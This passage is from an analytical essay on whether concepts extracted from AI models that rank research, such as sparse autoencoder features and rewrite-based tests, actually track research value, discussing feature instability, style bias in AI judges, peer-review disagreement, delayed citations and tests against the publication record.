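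Hull and Bihlo also trained one version of a smaller model without titles and another without abstracts. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.787 with the full text, 0.782 without titles and 0.777 without abstracts. So the original models relied on titles and abstracts even though the rest of the paper contained nearly the same information about citations. Retraining shows what a model could learn from the remaining text, not what drives an existing model's predictions. Hull and Bihlo see the small drops as a hopeful sign that such models can use the content of the research. However, an introduction often repeats the abstract, and the text they used also included journal names where available, so the retrained models may have used other shortcuts.

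### How reliable the features are

An edit can only test the vector that someone supplies, and vectors from sparse autoencoders have several weaknesses.

One reason is that features can look meaningful when they are largely random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, short descriptions predicted these features about as well as they predicted features from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a feature with a neat description need not represent a learned idea. However, the random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became more varied in later layers. Heap and colleagues also note that in earlier work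 on chess, trained networks gave much better features than random ones, so this problem may be worse for language models than for programs like AlphaZero.

Editing tests have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained normal autoencoders on Gemma 2 and others whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. They then used both kinds to edit facts, for instance by swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The normal autoencoders scored 0.72 and the nearly random ones 0.73. Completely random directions still scored about 0.6. The edits use a learned selection from tens of thousands of features, and a collection that large will contain combinations that work. A successful edit with many features is therefore weak evidence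 about any one of them.

Features also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model shared only 30% of their features, though they differed only in their random starting values. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. About 64% of features recurred in all three of their runs when each input could activate 64 features, 56% when it could activate 128, and only 3% when it could activate 256.

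McCoubrey and colleagues found the survey feature in all three of their set-ups, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection used in those set-ups started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably doesn't explain why the feature kept appearing, because the feature has a different position in each autoencoder's list, but nobody has checked whether it would appear with other seeds.

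A direction that appears in only one run can still drive the model's rankings, since an edit tests the direction itself and not how someone found it. Recurring features are a better place to start, though. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Removing stable features, which recurred in nearly every run, harmed the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. The unstable features of different runs still covered much the same region of the activations. The model might therefore represent an idea even though each run divides it among different vectors.

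Researchers who can't do many runs may be able to predict which features will recur. Lim and colleagues built a predictor from six measurements on a single run. When given one stable and one unstable feature, it rated the stable one higher 87% of the time.

A feature with a clear description may still respond to only some examples of its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts closely resembling those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features with good descriptions, 82 responded to at most half of these texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. If a feature described as "removes a hand-tuned step" missed most methods that do this, turning off the feature would barely change the rankings, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't affect them.

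### Rewriting the proposal

Another way to test whether a concept drives a model's rankings is to rewrite a proposal so that only the concept changes, then measure the change in score. Most work using this method studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Like research-value models, they rate the quality of a text.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as

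effect = average of [*R*(text with the attribute) − *R*(the same text without it)]

where *R* is the model's score. Usually only one of the two versions exists, so they have GPT-4o write the other. GPT-4o tends to change other things too, which can distort the result.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6, because it had no typos either, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of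 0. When they applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of an answer's length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

Rewriting twice removes the distortion if GPT-4o's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on whether the attribute is present. Research concepts may well violate the first condition. To make a proposal remove a hand-tuned step, the rewriter has to invent a mechanism that makes the step unnecessary, but to add such a step it only has to mention a setting that someone must adjust. The invented mechanism is a technical contribution that the reverse rewrite doesn't add, so the side effects wouldn't cancel out. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites to train reward models, treats perfect rewrites as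 unattainable and relies on approximations.

A rewrite matters for a ranking model if it changes the order. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the gap between the scores of a preferred answer and a rejected one, before and after a rewrite that removes surface features such as formatting or a wordy style. If a proposal leads its rival by 0.2 and loses 0.3 when someone tones down its language, it falls behind, which shows that the ranking depended on the language.

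Rewrites can also test whether people have named a concept correctly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They then added the behaviour GPT-4o named to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. If the explanation was right, the first change should raise the answer's score and the second should lower it. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. Experts who name a concept after reading a few high-scoring abstracts are making the same kind of guess, so they are likely to be wrong often.

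*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) took ideas from 600 papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions kept the content but used grander or more confident wording, while others lost their supporting substance or gained a logical flaw. Language model judges scored the more substantial version higher in only 50% of comparisons, and in 55% when the weaker version had the more persuasive style. Ties counted as failures, so these figures don't mean the judges were guessing. Rewording alone moved some ideas into or out of the top of the ranking. Giving the judges information about each text's style raised the figures to 76% and 90%.

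Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviewing systems respond to flawed reasoning. They had a language model introduce flaws into nearly 150 AI papers, for example by lowering a reported score from 0.907 to 0.807 so that the results no longer supported the conclusion. They expected the systems to become more critical and to comment more on soundness, but the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

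A rewritten proposal describes research that nobody has done, so there is no outcome to compare a model's score with. An invented mechanism might not work.

### Why the correlation with value stays open

Suppose a concept has a correlation of 0.6 with a model's score, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true research value. The concept's correlation with true research value could then be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99, so that correlation may not be positive.

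To see why, put the concept *C*, the score *S* and the value *V* on scales where each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then split the concept into a part that follows the score and a remainder *e* that has no correlation with it, and do the same for value with a remainder *f*:

*C* = 0.6*S* + 0.8*e*

*V* = 0.5*S* + 0.87*f*

The remainders also have a variance of 1, and the numbers in front of them make the total variances come out right (0.6² + 0.8² = 1, for example). On these scales, the correlation between two quantities is the average of their product. When we multiply *C* by *V*, the *S* × *S* term contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The terms that pair *S* with a remainder average zero. The last term contributes 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69 times *q*, the correlation between the two remainders. If *a* is the correlation between concept and score, and *b* is the correlation between score and value,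 the general formula is

correlation of concept and value = *ab* + *q*√(1 − *a*²)√(1 − *b*²)

Here *q* is the correlation between the part of the concept and the part of value that the score doesn't capture. It can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives the range of 0.3 ± 0.69. The formula guarantees a positive correlation between the concept and value only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If the concept's correlation with the score is 0.6, the score's correlation with value would have to exceed 0.8.

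Knowing that the concept is driving doesn't narrow this range. Imagine a model that scores papers on two unrelated qualities, soundness and boldness of claims, each with a variance of 1:

score = 0.8 × soundness + 0.6 × boldness

Boldness drives the score by construction, and its correlation with the score is 0.6. Suppose that true value is 0.92 × soundness − 0.39 × boldness. The score's correlation with value is then 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.6 × 0.39 ≈ 0.5, so the model is useful for ranking papers, but boldness's correlation with value is −0.39. Boldness would still pass a perfect rewriting test or a perfect activation-editing test, and anyone who learned the concept from this model would come to prefer exaggerated claims.

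A model can also predict an outcome label accurately without tracking research value. The best model that Hull and Bihlo trained had an ordinary correlation of 0.844 with citation rates (on a logarithmic scale), but they call citations a weak proxy for a paper's true impact. If, for illustration, citations had a correlation of 0.5 with research value, the model's correlation with value could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.89.

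### Four possible cases

Driving and tracking can combine in four ways:

| | Tracks research value | Does not track it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drives the rankings | Substantive support for an idea, with the judges to whom Ji and colleagues gave information about style | Grand or confident wording added to an unchanged idea, with the judges that received no such information |
| Does not drive them | Sound reasoning from results to conclusions, with the reviewing systems that Dycke and Gurevych tested | British instead of American spelling, with any model that ignores the difference |

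Experiments support the entries about what drives a model's rankings, but the entries about what tracks research value rest mostly on common sense. Few people would dispute that sound reasoning matters and spelling doesn't. Confident wording is less clear, because researchers with better ideas may write more confidently, which would make confident wording correlate with research value in ordinary papers. Ji and colleagues avoided this complication by keeping the idea the same and changing only the words. Common sense helps much less with unfamiliar concepts, which would be the most worth extracting.

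### Whether driving makes a concept a good candidate

One reply is that a concept driving an accurate model's rankings is at least a good candidate for tracking value, because such concepts are the obvious place to look for the source of the model's accuracy. The formula gives this some support. If the two remainders are unrelated, so that *q* is 0, the concept in the example has a correlation of 0.3 with value, which is higher than a direction chosen at random would usually have. Someone with a thousand candidates and enough money to investigate twenty would be sensible to start with those that drive the rankings.

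The argument is weaker for any single concept, because a model's accuracy comes from all of its concepts together. In the example with soundness and boldness, all the accuracy comes from soundness. Removing boldness from the score would raise the score's correlation with value from 0.5 to 0.92.

A better test is to remove the concept and check whether the model's rankings match real outcomes less well, not just whether they change. If they match less well, the concept was contributing to the accuracy. But this test needs a record of outcomes and is only as good as that record. If bold claims attract citations, for example, removing boldness would make the model worse at predicting citations even while making it better at recognising valuable research.

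A model can also be accurate because it uses shortcuts that work only in familiar conditions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Newborn to Impact* that papers in more prestigious venues receive more citations on average, but that citations vary widely within each level of prestige. They argue that models which rely on prestige do worse when the mix of papers changes, and underrate strong papers from outside the top venues. A concept based on prestige would drive such a model's rankings and improve them for most papers, but distort them for the unusual papers for which a new idea about research would be most useful.

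The label can also be wrong about those papers. Hull and Bihlo give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which laid the foundations of computer science but, by their account, went almost uncited for decades. A model that perfectly predicted early citations would have ranked the paper near the bottom, so the concepts driving that ranking would have counted against it.

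## The view that research outcomes are too few, too late and too disputed to check a concept

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it has a clear ground truth and Elo ratings. Research has nothing comparable, and on the sceptical view this leaves no adequate way to tell whether an extracted concept tracks research value. Research produces few outcomes, they can take years to arrive, and people disagree about which ones are good. Nobody learns what untried projects would have produced, and researchers who act on a model's predictions can change the outcomes.

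### Khosrowi's four concerns

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi argues on philosophical grounds for caution about AI systems that predict discoveries or recommend what to study next. He says there is currently neither the evidence nor an agreed standard for telling whether these systems steer research towards projects worth pursuing, though he does not claim that checking them is impossible.

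One concern is that it is often unclear what these systems predict. A model may correctly predict that researchers will soon connect a certain material with a certain property, but only because two well-connected institutes with those specialities tend to explore each other's topics. Khosrowi warns against concluding that a project is worth doing because a model predicts that it is likely. This concern is well founded and applies directly to extracted concepts such as McCoubrey and colleagues' features for surveys and popular technologies.

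Khosrowi also doubts that such systems can do more than recombine familiar ideas. Recent results in mathematics weaken this concern. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls this arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. An OpenAI model had already proved a weaker statement about the same problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the model's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet it also quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Recombining known ideas can evidently produce results that experts did not expect. But people had posed both problems, so these successes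 are little evidence of whether a model can recognise a good question that nobody has asked.

A third concern is that more data won't settle disagreements about values, such as whether a treatment for a rare disease matters more than a better climate forecast. One reply is that people could set the goal and let the system rank ways of reaching it. Khosrowi objects that goals often change as research proceeds. For example, many questions about fairness in machine learning came up only as the field advanced. This objection is convincing for broad research programmes, but less so for a narrow goal such as training an accurate image classifier on mislabelled pictures, where people can agree beforehand on what counts as success.

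Khosrowi devotes the most space to the concern that predictions can be performative, meaning that they affect what they predict. If an economist forecasts that a bank will run short of cash, customers may withdraw their money and cause the shortage. Researchers may take up a topic because a model predicted that it would do well.

Human experts have versions of all these problems. Khosrowi replies that automation makes them worse because it can spread one system's flaws across a whole field. That is a good reason to be careful about relying on a research-value model, but it doesn't make the model's concepts harder to check than supervisors' advice to their students, which nobody has checked against a simulator either.

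### Too few outcomes

A rough calculation shows how many outcomes a check would need. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of observations is then about

*n* = 7.85 × variance / (difference)²

where 7.85 comes from the two percentages.

In chess, a gain of 10 Elo points raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.5 to 0.5144, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If no game ended in a draw, the variance would be 0.25, and the study would need

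*n* = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0144² ≈ 9,500 games.

Draws reduce the variance, so this is an upper limit. If 60% of the games were draws, about 3,800 would be enough.

For research, imagine a trial in which half of the project teams learn a concept, and this raises their success rate from 10% to 13%. The variances of the two groups add up to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.2031, so the trial would need

*n* = 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 projects in each group.

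The research trial therefore needs fewer observations than the chess match, about 3,540, but each one takes much longer to produce. If a game takes a minute, 100 computers can finish the 9,500 chess games in about an hour and a half, whereas the trial takes 3,540 years of work if each project occupies one researcher for a year.

The assumptions are also optimistic, because a rise from 10% to 13% is a large improvement for one idea to make. If success means something rarer, and the concept raises its rate from 1% to 1.3%, each group needs about 19,800 projects. Testing several concepts also requires more projects. If 20 useless concepts were each tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, one would pass on average. Lowering the rate to 0.25% for each concept would correct for this, but would raise the original requirement from 1,770 projects per group to about 3,370.

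### Outcomes that arrive late

Some papers get little attention for decades and then become important. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this delay for 22 million papers. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. They then add up how far the paper fell below that line:

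*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in that year. Dividing by *c*ₜ gives a shortfall more weight in years when the paper had few citations. If a paper has no citations in its first calendar year, one in each of the next four, and 25 in the sixth, the line rises by 5 a year, the shortfalls are 4, 9, 14 and 19, and *B* is 46. A paper whose citations rose steadily to 25 would score 0.

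A 1906 paper on adsorption has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on the statistical method of principal components. In 1935, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen published a paper questioning whether quantum mechanics is complete, and its citations began rising sharply in 1994.

A paper's importance can also depend on later work. A 1977 study by Zachary of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers started using the social network it described to test methods for finding communities in networks. Anyone who had called the study important in 1977 would have looked wrong for decades. Delayed recognition often comes from another field. Among the thousand papers whose recognition was most delayed, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

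A long delay followed by heavy citation must be rare, because the most delayed 1% of papers in Ke and colleagues' data starts at a score of about 33, which would include the imaginary paper above that waited only five years. Ke and colleagues nevertheless found no clear boundary between delayed and ordinary papers, and conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. An earlier study, which *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* describes, found that only 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were neglected at first and highly cited later. Even if only 1% of all papers are highly cited, that is about one in 77 highly cited papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) likewise treats it as normal for a well-cited paper to get most of its credit within three to five years.

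Waiting five years is enough to get a fair idea of most papers' eventual citations. But if an unfamiliar concept picks out work that is ahead of its time, a five-year check will tend to reject the concept, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

The delay also depends on whose recognition is measured. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated *B*, a measure of delayed recognition, for 852,919 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, so the papers that scientists recognised late were largely different from those that inventors recognised late. Some delays may have little to do with the research itself. *Delayed Recognition* lists causes such as authors' poor communication or low standing in their field.

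### Disagreement about quality

Asking experts to rate finished work avoids the wait, but experts often disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so random decisions at that rate would have differed on about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

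The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One side picked 29 papers for talks or similar honours and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls these two experiments the only direct measurements. Huang estimated disagreement at another conference, ICLR, from public review scores and got 20–25% for the years 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang simulated the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, the method gave 21.9%, while the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

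Some of the disagreement was about borderline cases. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate for 2021 fell from 23% to 16%. The organisers also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and about a third of the time even co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. If every pair had a right answer, and each reviewer independently found it with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² would be 0.61 and *p* would be about 0.73. Such a reviewer would be useful but would still choose the wrong paper about 27% of the time, whereas the rules of chess determine the result of a game with certainty.

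How much reviewers' disagreement matters depends on its cause. If they share a standard but apply it with random errors, a concept can still be checked, but the check needs more papers. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586 in 2021, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives 0.55 for 2014. With errors of the size seen in 2021, a concept whose correlation with quality is 0.3 would have a correlation of 0.3 × √0.586 ≈ 0.23 with one committee's scores, so detecting it would take about 147 papers instead of 85. If reviewers value different things, the average score is a compromise between their standards. If they share a mistake, adding reviewers won't remove it.

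Reviewers' scores also don't clearly predict citations. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that they found no correlation between quality scores and later citations among accepted papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlation as 0.051 and points out a likely reason, that accepted papers all have fairly high scores and so vary little. Cortes and Lawrence did find a correlation among 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets. Reviewers seem able to tell weak papers from good ones but unable to identify which good papers are important, and a new concept about research would be most useful for identifying those.

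AI reviewers may not solve the problem of disputed outcomes. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagree less often than human committees do, but judges can agree because they share a weakness, such as the sensitivity to wording that Ji and colleagues found.

### Research that nobody tried

In chess, anyone can play a rejected move to see how it turns out, but research leaves a record mainly of the projects that someone chose, funded and published. Khosrowi notes that systems trained on this record learn from a heavily filtered sample, though their most useful suggestions may be promising directions that researchers are unlikely to take.

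The filter can make a useful or harmless concept look bad. In an invented example, 100 proposals have the concept "the method removes a hand-tuned step" and 100 do not. In each group, 20 would succeed if funded. Funders like the concept, so they fund most proposals that have it and only the most impressive of the others.

| | Funded | Successes among them | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
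| With the concept | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| Without it | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Removing a hand-tuned step makes no difference to the chance of success, but in the record it appears to more than halve it. If the missing outcomes could be anything from all failures to all successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 18% to 38% with the concept, and from 10% to 90% without it. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges.

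Funding some proposals by lottery would help, because it would show what happens to projects that funders normally turn down. NeurIPS came close to doing this by accident when it accepted most of the papers that two committees reviewed and at least one recommended, including 92 that it would otherwise have rejected. Their later citations could show how papers fare when one committee would have rejected them. But the research for these papers was already done, so the citations couldn't show what would have happened to projects that never started.

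### Predictions that change the outcome

A correct prediction about past research can't have influenced that research. But Khosrowi argues that once researchers read a model's predictions, the accuracy of those predictions becomes ambiguous, because the model may have identified good work or merely led researchers to pursue whatever it named.

Suppose 200 equally good papers would each receive ten citations. A model labels a random 100 of them as promising, readers follow the advice, and those papers receive 15 citations each. The labels now match the citation counts perfectly, although they had nothing to do with the papers' quality. Teaching a concept could have the same effect. If many reviewers learn to admire methods that remove a hand-tuned step, papers that use such methods will do better in review whether or not they are more valuable.

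Of the five obstacles, this one is the easiest to avoid. Researchers can keep a model's predictions secret until the outcomes are in, or publish them for a random half of the papers and test them on the other half. They can also test predictions against existing results that are not yet public. Khosrowi describes how a team at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, how genes move between bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism that the team had confirmed by experiment but not published. This is only one case, but the system's answer can't have influenced the result.

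### What faster research changes

The obstacles are harder to overcome together than separately, because avoiding one often creates another. Experts can rate a concept quickly, but they disagree. People counting citations get the same number, but citations partly measure attention. Waiting for long-term results avoids some early mistakes, but few people may still care about the concept by then.

Defenders of checking can reply that a single chess game is also weak evidence about a concept. A player who gains 10 Elo points is barely more likely to win the next game. Chess concepts are easy to check because games are easy to repeat, and AI is now making some research easy to repeat as well.

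In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. The success rate was about 9%, close to the 10% in the earlier example. A trial with 3,540 attempts would be a little smaller than what OpenAI has already done. If failures cost as much as successes, the trial would cost between about $350,000 and $3.5 million. Researchers could give half of the AI agents a concept about how to approach a problem and count how many more problems they solved than the other half.

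Answers also come quickly. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The total is growing fast too. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

In mathematics, then, AI has largely solved the problem of research outcomes being too few and too late. This isn't yet true of every field, or even of all mathematics. Left to Solve, a website that offers open problems to AI agents and uses a proof checker to judge their answers, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 of them have been stated in Lean. Even if an agent designs it quickly, a study of whether a drug prevents heart disease still has to follow patients for years.

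Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Leech and colleagues assess significance, originality and practical use separately from correctness. They call the weaker result on the Riemann hypothesis unprecedented in significance but list its practical use as "none". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for many things, some practical. If so, part of the theorems' value depends on later work, as it did with Zachary's study.

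Even the lists of important problems rely on substitutes for importance. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which measures attention, much as citations do. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by combining language models' judgments of which of two problems is more important, and states that the ranking is not an expert consensus. A trial that counts solutions could test a concept that helps agents solve problems, but not a concept for recognising which problems matter, because a trivial solution counts as much as a profound one.

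Cheap attempts reduce the problem of untried research. Agents can work on questions that no funder would support, and reporting solutions out of 4,000 attempts also shows how many failed, whereas journals seldom publish failures. But someone had to write down each of those questions first. A list of open problems leaves out any direction that depends on a definition or theory nobody has proposed, and solving the listed problems faster won't by itself show what those directions would have produced.

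## The view that the record of past research can serve as the check

Millions of past papers already have outcomes on record, so a check need not wait for new ones. Anyone can look up how many citations a paper has, which journal published it, or how its method scored on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods). People who would rely on this record argue that a concept tracks research value if it picks out papers that later did well, provided the model that supplied the concept had not learned how those papers did. If the model's training data ended in December 2024, for example, papers from 2025 can serve as the test.

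Researchers have tested whole research-value models in roughly this way, often with good results. But a useful model can contain a misleading concept, as in the example with soundness and boldness, so each concept would need its own test.

### Testing a single concept

Researchers would fix the concept's definition before looking at any outcomes. For a concept vector, they would record the model, the layer, the tokens to read and the direction. They should also commit to an outcome label and a prediction, for example that papers whose method removes a hand-tuned step will gather more citations. Otherwise they could try many definitions and labels and keep whichever combination worked.

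Next they would collect papers published after the cutoff. The cutoff has to be later than any training data used for the research-value model or the language model it was built from, and later than any papers that helped researchers find or name the concept.

They would then pair papers from the same narrow field and the same month, one scoring high on the concept and the other scoring low. If the concept is unrelated to the outcome, the high-scoring paper should do better in about half the pairs.

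Matching can't make two papers alike in every way, so the researchers can also estimate the influence of several differences at once:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(*c*_A − *c*_B) + γ(*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *p* is the probability that paper A does better than paper B, *c* is the concept score, and *x* is another factor that might matter, such as the authors' earlier citations. The equation can have one such term for each rival explanation. If β is above zero, the concept helps predict which of two otherwise similar papers does better. With β = 0.2, for instance, the paper that scores one unit higher on the concept has a 55% chance of doing better.

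By the sample-size formula for the chess match, detecting a win rate of 55% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 785 pairs, or about 1,500 with the stricter threshold for testing 20 concepts. Past papers can easily supply that many pairs for a common concept, whereas the imagined trial with project teams needed 3,540 years of work.

Venue is harder to adjust for than topic or author. A concept might predict citations only because editors like it and their journals have many readers. But an idea's value may also be what gets it into a better journal. Comparing papers only within one journal would then hide part of the concept's real effect. It makes sense to report the result both with and without adjusting for venue.

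### Predicting citations

Scientific Judge, the model that picks the more cited of two papers, shows how much a model can learn from the record. Tong and colleagues drew its training pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. In each pair, the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. The main test used 1,000 pairs with those minimums raised to 32 citations and 50%. The model saw each pair in both orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

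The best version of Scientific Judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before this training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored nearly as well overall, at 81.6%, and did better in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, published after those in its training pairs, Scientific Judge scored 83.1%, so what it learned carried over to new papers.

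Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge was just recognising successful authors or popular topics. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subfield. Another 245 pairs had very similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model. Training raised the accuracy of the two models they tried by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs. Recognising authors or topics therefore seems to explain little of what the judge learned, though one professor's papers can still differ in their co-authors and venues.

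The same pairs could test a single concept, but rare concepts would be harder to test. If the two papers differed on the concept in all 541 pairs, the test could detect a win rate as low as about 56%. If they differed in only one pair out of ten, 54 pairs would remain, and the win rate would have to be at least about 69% to be detected.

A more basic objection is that more visible papers get more citations. The survey feature that McCoubrey and colleagues found would probably pass a test on new papers, because surveys do attract citations. Tong and colleagues tried their judge on scores from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of papers in news, social media and other online sources. Training on citations raised its accuracy at picking the paper with more online attention from 78.1% to 86.3%. They count this as evidence that the judge's skill generalises, but it is equally consistent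 with the judge having learned what gets noticed.

The judge also did less well in an unfamiliar field. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, training raised its accuracy only from 65.0% to 70.6%. About 83% of the training pairs came from physics, so a concept extracted from this model would need a separate test in any field where people wanted to use it.

### Proposed ideas that only models have judged

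Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models then voted on which ideas would gather more citations, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time.

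The figure was 73.0% when Tong and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on citations, which means much of the improvement had nothing to do with the citation record. The three voting models picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But the new ideas have no citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested them by experiment. Ji and colleagues found that rewording alone can change how such judges rank ideas.

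Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to make this kind of evaluation less circular. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, divided each paper's citations by its age, and sorted the papers into five bins, from at most 0.32 citations a year to at least 40. A language model extracted a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out the results. Given the goal and the idea, their reward model predicted the right bin 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. The reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the true bins.

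Kale and colleagues criticise Scientific Judge's training data because the two papers in a pair can have different goals, which allows a model to favour the more popular topic. Their own data have a similar weakness: each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so their reward model can also predict citations from the popularity of the goal. The 48.0% doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks different ideas for the same goal, which it has to do when training an idea generator.

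They took two precautions against circularity. First, they trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the idea generator on the other, so the generator could not benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. Second, they had three GPT models judge whether the generated idea for each goal was impactful relative to the idea in the real paper. A success earned 1 point if the real paper was in the lowest citation bin and 5 points if it was in the highest. By majority vote, 51.7% of the trained generator's ideas succeeded, compared with 30.7% for the original model.

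The points allow a rough check on the judges. If their votes were unrelated to citations, the successful ideas would have earned about 2.93 points each, the average over all the real papers. They earned about 1.48, so most successes came against papers with few citations. The judges may have recognised strong ideas, or they may only have recognised famous papers.

Even so, the points record what happened to the real paper, not to the generated idea. The judges also applied very different standards, with GPT-4.1 passing 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. Other evidence suggests that such judges are unreliable on new proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model they tested agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of unpublished AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

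Another approach is to compare proposals with what researchers did next. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a research question and some earlier papers, then scored each proposal by how closely it resembled the most similar paper from 2025. Training on papers from 2024 raised their largest model's score from 63.0 to 69.7. Here too a language model judged the resemblance, but it compared the proposals with research that people had done.

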